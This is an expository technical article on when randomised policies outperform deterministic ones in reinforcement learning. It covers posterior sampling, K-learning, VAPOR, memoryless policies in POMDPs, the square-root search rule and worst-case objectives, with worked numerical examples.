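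Posterior sampling is another alternative that needs little computation, because the agent solves an ordinary MDP for the hypothesis it has drawn instead of planning over its future beliefs. It keeps trying policies that might be optimal and stops trying those that the evidence has ruled out. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a result by Guha and Munagala that, in two-armed bandits, posterior sampling chooses the inferior arm on average at most twice as often as the policy that minimises such choices.

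However, posterior sampling takes only actions that would be optimal if the agent knew the correct hypothesis, so it never takes an action just for the information, such as listening for the tiger. Suppose the agent has a fourth action, D, which gives a reward of 5.8 and reveals the correct hypothesis. Taking D first gives the highest expected total reward, 15.8, but posterior sampling never takes it because under each hypothesis either A or B gives a higher reward than D.

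### What the regret guarantees promise

The standard guarantee for posterior sampling limits its regret, averaged over the prior. The proof starts from the fact that, given the evidence so far, the sampled environment has the same probability distribution as the true one, so the best achievable return is the same for both on average. The expected regret in an episode is therefore the average gap between what the chosen policy would earn in the sampled environment and what it earns in the true one. This gap can be large only if the sample is wrong about the places the policy visits, and visiting them gives the agent evidence to correct the error.

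Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, settled how well the unmodified method does. With S states, A actions, K episodes and H steps per episode, they prove that its total regret grows no faster than

√(S A H³ K)

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as K grows. Four times as many episodes lead to about twice the total regret, so the average regret per episode halves. No algorithm can achieve a better rate for every prior. The earlier bound for arbitrary priors grew in proportion to S instead of its square root, and sharper results needed assumptions such as independence between different parts of the environment. Goo and Hong allow any correlations, including the kind in the three-action example, where A's reward is high exactly when B's is low.

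An average over the prior can hide poor performance in particular environments. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that posterior sampling may learn slowly in some hard cases, and that several modified algorithms achieve tight worst-case bounds by making the agent optimistic about what it has not yet tried.

An agent could get the same guarantee without randomness. For any random rule, at least one fixed sequence of draws does as well as the average, and an agent that used that sequence would follow a deterministic rule. Finding the sequence could be as hard as the original planning problem, so drawing at random is useful in practice.

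Calculating the probabilities for posterior sampling can be hard too. In *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, Ho, Singh and Guo (2026) derive formulas for the probability that each action is optimal when an agent has to reach a goal. They find that the calculation scales poorly with the number of states and actions, so they also use approximate sampling. The optimal policy in their problem is deterministic, and the agent randomises only because it doesn't know which policy is optimal.

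### What the inference view leaves out

Softmax policies need even less computation than posterior sampling, but they can explore very badly. O'Donoghue and colleagues make this criticism of the approach, described earlier, that derives the softmax policy through a probability calculation. They argue that it ignores epistemic uncertainty, and therefore the value of learning about the reward.

In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, another always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal probability, and the rest give slightly less than 1. An agent that chooses only once should take the action that gives 1, but one that chooses many times should try the unknown action first. If that action gives 2, the agent can keep taking it and has no regret. Otherwise the agent gets −2 instead of 1 and never takes the action again, so its regret is 3. The expected regret is 1.5, and trying the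 unknown action is worthwhile if there are more than three rounds.

Under posterior sampling, the agent takes the unknown action with probability one half in each round until it learns the action's reward. If the reward is 2, the agent's regret is 1 for each round it waits, and it waits one round on average. If the reward is −2, the agent eventually tries the action and its regret is 3. The average regret is therefore 2, though the paper gives it as 2.5.

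With ten actions and a temperature of 1, a softmax agent takes the unknown action only 4 per cent of the time, so it needs about 25 rounds to learn that action's reward. If the reward turns out to be 2, the agent still takes the action only 23 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature would make the agent take the action more often once it knows the reward is 2, but the agent would take longer to learn this. At a temperature of 0.1, it would try the unknown action about once in 200,000 rounds.

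The inference approach does poorly here because it ignores how an action changes the agent's future beliefs, not because it uses softmax. In the two-round example, applying softmax to the mean rewards gives an expected total of 13.5. If the agent instead calculates what each action is worth over both rounds (15.5, 14.5 and 12) and applies softmax to those values, it takes A with probability 0.72 and C with probability 0.02, and its expected total rises to 15.16.

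O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the methods on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent falls one row at each step and moves left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent has to go right every time. With 20 such steps, an agent moving at random would succeed about once in a million attempts. The number of episodes needed by soft Q-learning, which uses softmax with an entropy bonus, grew exponentially with the size of the grid, but posterior sampling and K-learning performed well. The researchers found the same pattern with neural networks. They acknowledge that the inference approach is easy to implement and works extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty.

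### K-learning puts the uncertainty into the values

K-learning keeps the softmax formula but changes the values that go into it. O'Donoghue, in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2021), starts from an agent that seeks risk when it is uncertain about the environment. In place of an action's mean value, this agent uses

τ log E[exp(Q/τ)]

where the average E is over the posterior. This is never less than the mean, and it is higher when the posterior is more spread out. If the agent's beliefs about Q follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals

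μ + σ²/(2τ)

The spread enters through the second term, which works like a bonus for trying actions the agent knows little about. For problems with several steps, O'Donoghue replaces the exact calculation with a bound that the agent can compute. In this bound, the bonus for an action in a given state is inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has taken it there.

In the example with ten actions, this reverses the effect of lowering the temperature. The table gives the probability of taking the unknown action:

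| Temperature | Softmax over mean rewards | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.000005 | 0.999 |

As the temperature approaches zero, K-learning takes the unknown action every time, as the Bayes-optimal policy does in the first round. Here, more uncertainty makes the agent more likely to take one particular action, so it does not always make the policy more random.

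The bonus alone would not make the policy deterministic once the agent knew the rewards, because K-learning at a fixed temperature would then be ordinary softmax. O'Donoghue therefore lowers the temperature as the agent gains experience, either on a fixed schedule or by choosing the value that gives the tightest bound. With no uncertainty left and a temperature of zero, the soft maximum becomes an ordinary maximum and the agent takes the best action. K-learning's regret bound matched the best then known for posterior sampling, apart from logarithmic factors.

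### Tarbouriech and colleagues give each action its own temperature

K-learning uses one temperature for the whole environment. Tarbouriech and colleagues instead let it vary with how uncertain the agent is about each action in each state. They call their method VAPOR. In a task with a fixed number of steps and known transitions, let m(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at a given step. VAPOR chooses these probabilities to maximise

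Σ m(s, a) [ R̄(s, a) + σ(s, a)²/(2τ(s, a)) − τ(s, a) log m(s, a) ]

where σ(s, a) measures the spread of the agent's beliefs about that reward. The second term in the brackets is a bonus for uncertainty, as in K-learning. The third is an entropy bonus with its own weight τ(s, a), which applies to how often the agent visits each state and action, not just to its choices within a state.

The method sets each temperature to the value that makes the expression as small as possible, which is σ/√(−2 log m). The two bonuses are then equal, and the objective becomes

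Σ m(s, a) [ R̄(s, a) + σ(s, a) √(−2 log m(s, a)) ]

So every term that could make the policy random is multiplied by the posterior's spread, σ. If σ is zero everywhere, only the mean reward remains, so the objective is linear in m and some sharp policy is optimal.

In the three-action example, we can set σ to 5 for A and B, since the reward for each is either 0 or 10, and to 0 for C. VAPOR then takes A with probability 0.53 and B with probability 0.47, and never takes C. If the agent knew that the rewards were 5.5, 4.5 and 6, it would take C every time. A softmax policy with a fixed temperature would have the same probabilities in both cases.

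When the transitions are also unknown, Tarbouriech and colleagues replace them with their average and increase σ to compensate. They prove that the resulting method has a regret bound like that of K-learning. Their corridor example shows again that uncertainty need not produce a random policy. The reward at the far end is either +1 or −1, and VAPOR walks straight there in the first episode, as the Bayes-optimal policy does. Posterior sampling needs two episodes on average, and soft Q-learning needs a number that grows exponentially with the corridor's length.

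VAPOR is hard to use with large neural networks, so the researchers also tested a simpler version that applies the entropy bonus only to the choice of action and weights it by the agent's estimated uncertainty. On 57 Atari games, this version needed about half as much experience as a standard agent to reach that agent's peak performance. It needed about two thirds as much experience as the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

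These methods only approximate planning over beliefs. VAPOR would split its choice between A and B even in a final round, when it could no longer use what it learned. Its expected reward would be 5.03, compared with 6 for taking C.

### Language models that adapt as they go

Researchers have recently applied the same ideas to language models. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses language models to carry out the steps of posterior sampling, because exact planning over beliefs is intractable in all but a few cases. In *Beyond Markovian* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead train models with an objective based on the Bayes-adaptive MDP. They want to explain when a model solving a mathematics problem should abandon a failing approach and go back.

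They show that if the environment is known, an optimal policy is deterministic and never needs to go back, because it can give the right answer immediately. But suppose there are four possible answers, each equally likely to be correct, and the correct one gives a reward of 1. A policy that settles on one answer has an expected return of 1/4, whether it always gives the same answer or draws one at random. A policy that can use the reward from each attempt can try the answers in a fixed order until it finds the correct one, so it gets an expected return of 1 without randomness.

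To train a model this way, Zhang and colleagues generate several candidate answers to each problem and treat each as a hypothesis about the reward. A candidate loses weight when the rewards it predicts don't match those observed. On mathematics benchmarks, the trained models were more accurate than models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and used up to 50 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The researchers attribute the gain to more efficient exploration, because how often a model backtracked was not strongly related to its performance.

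*ECHO* (2026) proves a similar result for language agents that gather information over several turns. In its example, the agent must make the right choice at each of d turns, and it can work out each choice from what it has already observed. A policy that uses these observations always succeeds, whereas any policy that knows only which turn it is, including a random one, succeeds with probability at most 2^(1−d), or about 1 in 500 for ten turns.

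## Is a random policy better when the agent cannot remember?

A random policy can be better when the agent cannot remember. The earlier argument that a fixed list of actions can replace any random policy works only if the agent can tell its histories apart. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, so it has to treat many histories alike. In some problems a random memoryless policy does better than every deterministic memoryless policy, although an agent with enough memory would not need the randomness.

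### Two states that look alike

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of seeing the state, and different states can produce the same observation. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that produce the same observation. In state 1, action A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to state 2, while action B gives −R and leaves the agent in state 1. In state 2, B gives R and moves the agent to state 1, while A gives −R and leaves it in state 2.

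An agent that could see the state would earn R at every step. A memoryless agent with a sharp policy can only take A every time or B every time. If it always takes A, it earns R at most once, and then it is stuck in state 2 and loses R at every step. Tossing a fair coin at each step at least gives an average of zero. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and an even chance of starting in either state, the expected returns are:

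| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always A, or always B | −9 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | 9 |
| Take the right action in each state | 10 |

Alternating between the two actions is also deterministic, but the agent has to remember which action it took last. An agent that alternates makes at most one mistake, because a wrong first action leaves it in the same state, where the other action is right. Singh and colleagues point out that increasing R can make all these gaps arbitrarily large. The reward function is fully known here, so the random policy's advantage does not come from uncertainty about the reward.

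### Why the corner argument fails

If the agent takes A with probability p, its expected return in this example is

−9(1 − 2p)²

which is −9 at both ends and 0 in the middle. The best memoryless policy is therefore halfway between the two sharp ones.

Montúfar, Rauh and Ay note in *Uncertainty and Stochasticity of Optimal Policies* that the expected return is not a linear function of the action probabilities even when the agent sees the state, so this curvature alone doesn't explain why a random policy can be better for an agent that cannot remember. In the two-room example, always staying has an expected return of 11 and leaving at once has 9, but tossing a coin at each step gives 9.18 rather than the average of 10. The return still rises steadily as the agent becomes more likely to stay, so always staying is best. More generally, Müller and Montúfar (2021) prove in *The Geometry of Memoryless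 Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that if two policies in an ordinary MDP differ in only one state, the visit frequencies of every policy between them lie on a straight line between theirs. This means that no policy between them has a higher return than both. A memoryless agent that can't tell two states apart has to change its behaviour in both at once, so the visit frequencies can lie on a curve and a policy between the two can be best.

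The expected return is still linear in the visit frequencies. What changes is the set of visit frequencies that the agent can achieve. Acting alike in states 1 and 2 means that the ratio of A to B must be the same in both, so

m(1, A) × m(2, B) = m(1, B) × m(2, A)

This condition is not linear because it multiplies frequencies together, and it leaves only a curved slice of the polytope. The slice includes only two of the four corners (always A and always B). The corner with the highest return is not one of them, and the best remaining point need not be a corner. Müller and Montúfar derive these conditions for any finite POMDP and show that the problem becomes more complex as more states share an observation.

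There is a limit to how much randomness the agent needs. Montúfar and Rauh, in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, prove that if at most k states can produce an observation, some optimal memoryless policy mixes at most k actions when it receives that observation. Where an observation identifies the state, a single action is therefore enough. To see why, start from any policy and look for better action probabilities at one observation. We can maximise the average action value in one of the k states without letting it fall in the other k − 1. Those k − 1 requirements, plus the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, make k linear conditions, and so at most k probabilities have to be positive. (This is the same counting argument that showed the corners of the polytope to be sharp policies.)

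The actions in the mixture may differ from those the agent would take if it knew the state. Montúfar and colleagues explain that the agent may have to avoid any action that would be catastrophic in the wrong state and choose more conservative ones.

### Searching for an unknown goal

Eysenbach and Levine argue in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (learning with an entropy bonus) is the optimal solution to a problem in which the agent doesn't know its goal. If this held in general, uncertainty about the reward would be a reason to act at random.

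They imagine a cookie in one of two jars. An agent that always looks in the left jar never finds the cookie if it is in the right one. More generally, let pᵢ be the agent's probability that the goal is i. The goal stays the same throughout, and the agent keeps making attempts until it hits it. If it aims at goal i with probability πᵢ on every attempt, and i is the true goal, the average number of attempts is 1/πᵢ. Averaged over the agent's beliefs, the number of attempts is

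Σ pᵢ / πᵢ

We want the probabilities that make this as small as possible. Adding λ(Σ πᵢ − 1) and setting the derivative with respect to each πᵢ to zero gives

−pᵢ / πᵢ² + λ = 0

so πᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. Substituting this back gives a minimum of (Σ √pᵢ)² attempts. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the same minimum in a few lines from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also shows that no other set of probabilities attains it. The rule is older than its use in reinforcement learning. *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) credits it to Sundaresan, who studied how to guess a hidden value when each guess must be independent of the earlier ones.

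Suppose the agent believes the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1. The square roots of these probabilities are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the best memoryless policy is to look left with probability 0.75.

| Policy | Probability of looking left | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always look left | 1 | Infinite |
| Match the agent's beliefs | 0.9 | 2 |
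| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 2 |
| Square-root rule | 0.75 | 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 |
| Look left, then right | 1, then 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 |

Drawing one jar and committing to it also gives an infinite average, because the agent may commit to the wrong jar. In the corridor example, by contrast, the mistake was redrawing at every step.

Choosing goals in proportion to the agent's beliefs does no better than choosing uniformly at random. With n possible goals, both policies need n attempts on average, whatever the beliefs are. Under the matching policy, this is because each goal adds pᵢ/pᵢ = 1 to the average. Schneier on Security's *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (2010) quotes William Press making the same point about security screening: screening people in proportion to how suspicious they are is no more efficient than screening at random, because officers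 keep searching the same innocent people. Press also finds that the best rule is to screen in proportion to the square root of suspicion. Officers could avoid the repeated searches if they could keep a record of whom they had already cleared.

### What the agent loses by forgetting

The sharp policy in the last row of the table beats every random one. An agent that follows the square-root rule and finds nothing in the left jar will look there again with probability 0.75. It could avoid this with one bit of memory that records whether it has already looked there.

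The doctor in Eysenbach and Levine's own example relies on memory. The doctor prescribes a medicine without knowing which illness the patient has. If the medicine fails, the patient comes back the next week and the doctor recommends another. A doctor who followed the square-root rule would sometimes prescribe the medicine that had just failed.

Eysenbach and Levine state in an appendix that their agent is memoryless. They call this assumption "admittedly strong", but consider it realistic when the agent learns nothing about what the true task might be from failing at one task. In their problem, however, every failure rules out a goal. With 1,000 equally likely jars, one failure hardly changes the odds, but an agent that remembers its failures needs only 500.5 attempts on average, compared with 1,000 for the best memoryless agent.

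Suppose instead that someone hid the cookie again before each attempt, with the same odds, so that past failures gave no information about where it was. The agent should then always look left. It would succeed with probability 0.9 each time and need 1.11 attempts on average, while the square-root rule would need 1.43. So the rule is optimal only if past failures are informative and the agent can't use them.

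The advantage of memory is limited. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* cites a 1996 result by Arikan that trying M options in order of probability reduces the average number of attempts by at most a factor of 1 + log M compared with the square-root rule. In the two-jar example, the limit is 1.69, and the average falls from 1.6 attempts to 1.1, a factor of about 1.45.

Forgetting is also not enough to make randomness worthwhile. Suppose the memoryless agent gets ten attempts and receives a cookie each time it looks in the right place. It should always look left, which yields nine cookies on average, while the square-root rule yields seven. The agent's beliefs and lack of memory are the same as before, but the search no longer stops at the first success. With ten fixed attempts, the visit frequencies don't depend on where the cookie is, so only the mean reward matters. When the search ends at the first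 success, the visit frequencies do depend on the cookie's location, so replacing the uncertain reward with its mean is no longer valid.

### A reward that already contains the answer

Eysenbach and Levine use the entropy bonus only in the last step of their argument. They give the agent a reward of ½ log pᵢ for aiming at goal i. At a temperature of 1, the softmax policy is then proportional to exp(½ log pᵢ) = √pᵢ.

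The designed rewards are −0.05 for the left jar and −1.15 for the right. They differ from the task's own reward, which is 1 for finding the cookie and 0 otherwise, and which averages 0.9 for the left jar and 0.1 for the right on a single attempt. To get the square-root rule from these averages, the designer would have to set the temperature to 0.73. If the agent's beliefs were 0.99 and 0.01, the temperature would have to be 0.43. No fixed temperature works for both, so someone has to know the agent's beliefs and the right formula before the entropy method can produce the right policy.

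Almost any policy can be produced this way. A policy that gives every action a positive probability is the softmax policy for a reward equal to the logarithm of those probabilities. For tasks with several steps, Eysenbach and Levine prove that a suitable reward exists if some policy can achieve the square-root distribution over whole trajectories, but acknowledge that their proof doesn't provide a way to obtain it. When the goal is to end up in a particular state, they do specify the reward. It is half the log belief about the final state and action, and the agent receives it at the last step.

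They also argue the converse, that for any reward, learning with an entropy bonus is optimal for *some* search with an unknown goal. They suggest this could explain why it performs well in practice. But that search may have little in common with the problem the agent faces. In the three-action example, the softmax policy at a temperature of 1 would be optimal for a forgetful agent looking for a single hidden target if it believed the target was A with probability 0.26, B with 0.04 and C with 0.71. The agent in the example actually believes that A is the best action with probability 0.55, B with 0.45 and C with 0.

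Eysenbach and Levine tested the result on ten randomly generated problems, each with five actions. For each problem, they drew the five probabilities that made up the belief about the goal uniformly at random from all possible sets. When the agent tried an action, it received a reward equal to half the log of the believed probability that the action was the goal, plus random noise with a variance of 1. It kept a running estimate of each action's reward and chose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of these estimates. As the estimates improved, the expected number of attempts under the agent's policy approached the smallest number that a memoryless policy could achieve.

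The derivation already implies this outcome, since an agent that learns these rewards and applies softmax to them must end up with the square-root rule. The experiment confirms that the agent can learn the rewards from noisy samples. It compared the agent with the best memoryless policy, so it did not test whether an agent should forget its failures.

Eysenbach and Levine have a separate result in which an adversary chooses the reward, and that one doesn't depend on forgetting.

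### New environments as hidden states

Information can also be hidden from an agent that sees everything in front of it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. It learned to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so standard training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it would do so more than 5 per cent of the time, it should peek instead.

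The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot isn't sure how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues model this kind of uncertainty as an epistemic POMDP. At the start of each episode, we draw one environment from the agent's posterior, and the agent must act without knowing which one it is in. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return in the unknown environment. Peeking is a deterministic policy, so here the agent's uncertainty changes which action it should take but gives it no reason to randomise.

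Their experiment with pictures of clothing resembles the jar problem. The agent guesses which of ten types of clothing a picture shows. It gets a reward of −1 for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. The researchers trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard method that learns action values. On new pictures, if its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until it reached the limit. A version that guessed at random after its first mistake did better, and so did a version that tried the types in order of probability. All three did equally well on the training pictures.

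For this task, Ghosh and colleagues prove that going through the labels in order is optimal for an agent with memory, and that without memory the square-root rule is optimal if later mistakes count as much as earlier ones. They also give the expected return for other discount factors, which for a picture with label probabilities pᵢ is

−Σ pᵢ (1 − πᵢ) / (1 − γ(1 − πᵢ))

With γ = 0, only the first guess matters. The expression is then linear, so a deterministic policy is best. For two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, always choosing the likelier one remains optimal up to γ = ⅔. At γ = 0.9, the memoryless agent should choose it with probability 0.81, and this probability falls towards 0.75 as γ approaches 1. So an agent that can't remember may still gain nothing from randomness if it cares mostly about the near future.

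They also show that a sharp policy can be optimal in almost every environment the agent considers possible and still do worse than choosing uniformly at random. For example, suppose switching gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and −199 with probability 0.01, while staying always gives 0. Always switching then averages −1 per step, and tossing a coin averages −0.5. The coin does better than the policy most likely to be optimal, but worse than always staying, which is also a sharp policy and averages 0.

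### Random at the top, sharp below

Even when a memoryless agent should randomise, it should do so only where it is unsure. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, introduces the problem with an agent that has to name the animal in a picture. A sharp policy can repeat the same wrong answer for ever, whereas guessing blindly would eventually give the right one. But adding the same randomness everywhere is not optimal either.

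Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a tree. The agent goes left or right at each level, and the goal is either the leftmost or the rightmost end point, with equal probability. If the agent reaches any end point other than the goal, it returns to the top. The agent can see where it is in the tree, but it can't remember earlier attempts.

The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the top and then keeps going in the same direction. It needs no memory to do this, since an agent on the left side of the tree can see that it went left. With ten choices, the average number of attempts is:

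| Policy | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Always left | Infinite |
| Toss a coin at every level | 1,024 |
| Toss a coin at the top, then go the wrong way 10 per cent of the time at each level | 5.2 |
| Toss a coin at the top, then make no wrong turns | 2 |
| Go left all the way, then right all the way | 1.5 |

With 20 choices, the policy that makes wrong turns 10 per cent of the time needs 14.8 attempts, while the best memoryless policy still needs 2. Ghosh and colleagues prove that as the tree gets deeper, any policy that keeps at least a fixed amount of randomness in every state loses almost all its advantage over tossing a coin at every level. An entropy bonus that ignores the agent's posterior can therefore fail badly, even in a problem where the best memoryless policy is random. The last row again shows an agent with memory, which does not need a random policy.

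Ghosh and colleagues developed a method called LEEP to put randomness where the agent is unsure. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training environments and combines them. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. The combined policy goes left if all four would go left, but goes each way half the time if three would go left and one would go right. Training also penalizes each policy for straying far from the combined one.

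The researchers tested LEEP on four video games from the Procgen benchmark, which generates new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels of each game, LEEP did clearly better on new levels than PPO with an entropy bonus in three of the games, and about as well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's performance on new levels fell during training until it was worse than the random policy it had started from, but LEEP avoided this.

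Part of the gain came from having several policies. In the maze game, a mixture of four separately trained policies also beat PPO, though by less than LEEP did. Averaging the four policies' probabilities, instead of taking the highest, made LEEP worse. If three policies favoured left and one favoured right, an agent using the average would go right only 25 per cent of the time. The square-root rule also gives an unlikely option more than its share, so an agent that thinks an option is 25 per cent likely to be right would choose it about 37 per cent of the time.

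### Why anyone would use a memoryless policy

A designer can often add the missing memory. Müller and Montúfar note that a policy with finite memory is equivalent to a memoryless policy in a larger problem, where the agent also observes the contents of its memory. In the examples with the jars and the two identical states, one extra bit of memory is enough to make a deterministic policy better than any random policy without that bit.

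With unlimited memory, the agent can plan over its beliefs as described earlier, and some sharp policy is then optimal, but computing it is difficult. Müller and Montúfar cite proofs that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite and undecidable when it is infinite. Computer scientists therefore expect large finite problems to be intractable, and no algorithm can solve every problem with infinitely many steps. Finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard, but such policies are generally easier to optimise and good enough for some applications. Singh and colleagues, who proposed searching among random memoryless policies, say that saving computation is the only reason to restrict the agent to memoryless policies.

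## Is a random policy better against the worst case?

A random policy can do better than any deterministic one if the agent wants to maximize its worst-case expected reward rather than its average. The running example shows this once we remove C. A then gives a reward of 10 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, and B gives the reverse. An agent that takes A with probability q has an expected reward of 10q under hypothesis 1 and 10(1 − q) under hypothesis 2.

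| Policy | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Average over beliefs | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.55 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.05 | 4.5 |
| Fair coin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under maximin, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case, which here is the fair coin. Its expected reward is then 5 whichever hypothesis is correct, but on average it gets 0.5 less than it would by always taking A. Maximin does not use the probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, so more evidence for hypothesis 1 would not change the agent's choice unless it ruled out hypothesis 2 completely.

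A worst-case objective doesn't always call for randomness. If C were still available, taking it every time would guarantee 6.

### What the guarantee depends on

Tossing a coin helps because A and B can't both fail. If the agent knew only that each action's reward was between 0 and 10, both rewards might be 0, and no mixture would guarantee a reward above 0.

The guarantee also requires that the reward function not depend on how the coin lands, though it may depend on the probability of heads. If it could depend on the result, the worst case would always be the hypothesis under which the agent's action gets a reward of 0.

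Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, give a similar example with an urn that contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the ball has that colour and winning $1 otherwise. All the balls might have the named colour, so the worst case is a certain loss of $1. If the player names red with probability p, the worst-case expected payoff is −2|p − ½| dollars, and choosing by a fair coin raises it to zero. But a player who considered the two colours equally likely would already expect zero from naming either one, so the coin would add nothing.

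The coin's guarantee of 5 also depends on the agent following the result. Suppose a third action always pays 3. Before the toss, the coin has the better guarantee. But once the coin selects A, the worst case is 0, so an agent that reconsiders will switch to the safe action. It will do the same if the coin selects B, so its guarantee falls to 3. Delage and colleagues report a general consensus that people should gain nothing from a coin they see before deciding. In some theories, they can gain by committing in advance to follow a coin that lands later.

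Even with both conditions met, the guarantee is only an average over coin tosses, and the agent still gets 0 half the time. An agent that chooses twice under the same reward function can do better without a coin by taking A once and B once, which gives it exactly 10 in total under either hypothesis.

Eysenbach and Levine note that a maximin policy also maximises expected return for some weighted average of the candidate rewards. In the example, the weights are one half each, which gives both actions a mean reward of 5. Every policy is therefore optimal for that average, including the deterministic ones, but only the fair coin has the worst-case guarantee.

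### Guarding against regret

An agent may care about its regret instead of its lowest reward. The minimax-regret rule chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across the hypotheses. With only A and B, it selects the fair coin, because the best achievable reward is 10 under both hypotheses and so the policy with the highest worst-case reward also has the smallest worst-case regret.

The two rules can disagree when the best achievable reward differs between hypotheses. Suppose the agent chooses between A and a safe action that always gives a reward of 2. Under maximin, the agent always takes the safe action. This gives up 8 under hypothesis 1, whereas taking A gives up only 2 under hypothesis 2. If the agent takes A with probability q, its regret is 8(1 − q) under hypothesis 1 and 2q under hypothesis 2. Both equal 1.6 at q = 0.8.

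| Policy | Lowest expected reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 2 |
| Always safe | 2 | 8 |
| A with probability 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

An agent that minimises its average regret over its beliefs still has no reason to randomise, because minimising average regret is the same as maximising expected return. A mixture can be better when the agent instead minimises its maximum regret over the hypotheses.

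### Reading the entropy bonus as a worst case

Since worst-case objectives can favour random policies, an entropy bonus might be a way of preparing for the worst. Eysenbach and Levine prove a precise version of this idea. They start from the fact that, for any two policies π and q,

−Σ π(a) log q(a) = H(π) + KL(π ‖ q)

The left side is smallest when q = π, where it equals H(π). Adding the expected reward to both sides gives

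Σ π(a) r(a) + H(π) = min over q of Σ π(a) [r(a) − log q(a)]

The left side is the entropy-regularised objective at a temperature of 1. The right side is the policy's worst expected reward when an imagined adversary can replace r(a) with r(a) − log q(a), for any q it chooses. The same holds over several steps, with a separate set of probabilities q in each state.

In the paper's example, one arm gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1. The softmax policy takes the better arm with probability 0.73. The adversary does best by setting q equal to the policy, which changes the rewards to 2 − log 0.73 and 1 − log 0.27. Both are about 2.31, so the agent has no reason to prefer either arm.

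| Policy | Expected reward with the original rewards | Worst case over the altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better arm | 2 | 2 |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 2.19 |
| Softmax | 1.73 | 2.31 |

The adversary has raised both rewards. It can't lower a reward, because it subtracts the logarithm of a probability, and that logarithm is never positive. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that every altered reward function is in this sense easier than the original. The guarantee of 2.31 therefore gives no protection against rewards that turn out lower than expected.

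The researchers tested the theorem on ten random problems with five arms each. An agent with an entropy bonus learned a policy with the best possible worst case, while fictitious play, an older method for solving two-player games, failed to do so unless it could see the rewards of arms it hadn't pulled. They let the adversary choose only from the altered rewards in the theorem, so the experiment shows that the agent can learn the policy, but not whether those are the right rewards to guard against.

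### Which rewards the adversary can choose

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, get a more natural set by penalising the KL divergence from a uniform policy instead of rewarding entropy. As before, this shifts the objective only by a constant, but the adversary can now change r to any r′ for which the average of

exp((r(a) − r′(a))/τ)

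over the actions is at most 1. It can lower some rewards if it raises others enough. In the two-armed example at a temperature of 1, it lowers the better arm from 2 to 1.62 and raises the other from 1 to 1.62.

This also explains a disagreement about temperature. Eysenbach and Levine found that a higher temperature shrinks the set of altered rewards, which seemed to mean that more entropy makes a policy less robust. Under Brekelmans and colleagues' definition, the set grows with the temperature and always includes the original rewards. As the set grows, the guarantee falls, approaching 1.5 in the two-armed example.

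Brekelmans and colleagues also calculated how the adversary would change the rewards of an agent in a small grid. The agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water, until the agent is indifferent between its actions. Few designers would worry that their reward function was wrong in this way.

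The set of altered rewards depends on the original reward, the temperature and the reference policy, but not on any evidence about what the reward might be. In the earlier example, the agent's mean rewards for A and B are 5.5 and 4.5, so at a temperature of 1 it takes A with probability 0.73. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem guarantees this policy an expected reward of at least 5.81 under every altered reward in the set. But if hypothesis 2 is true, the policy's expected reward is 2.69, while choosing by a fair coin would give 5.

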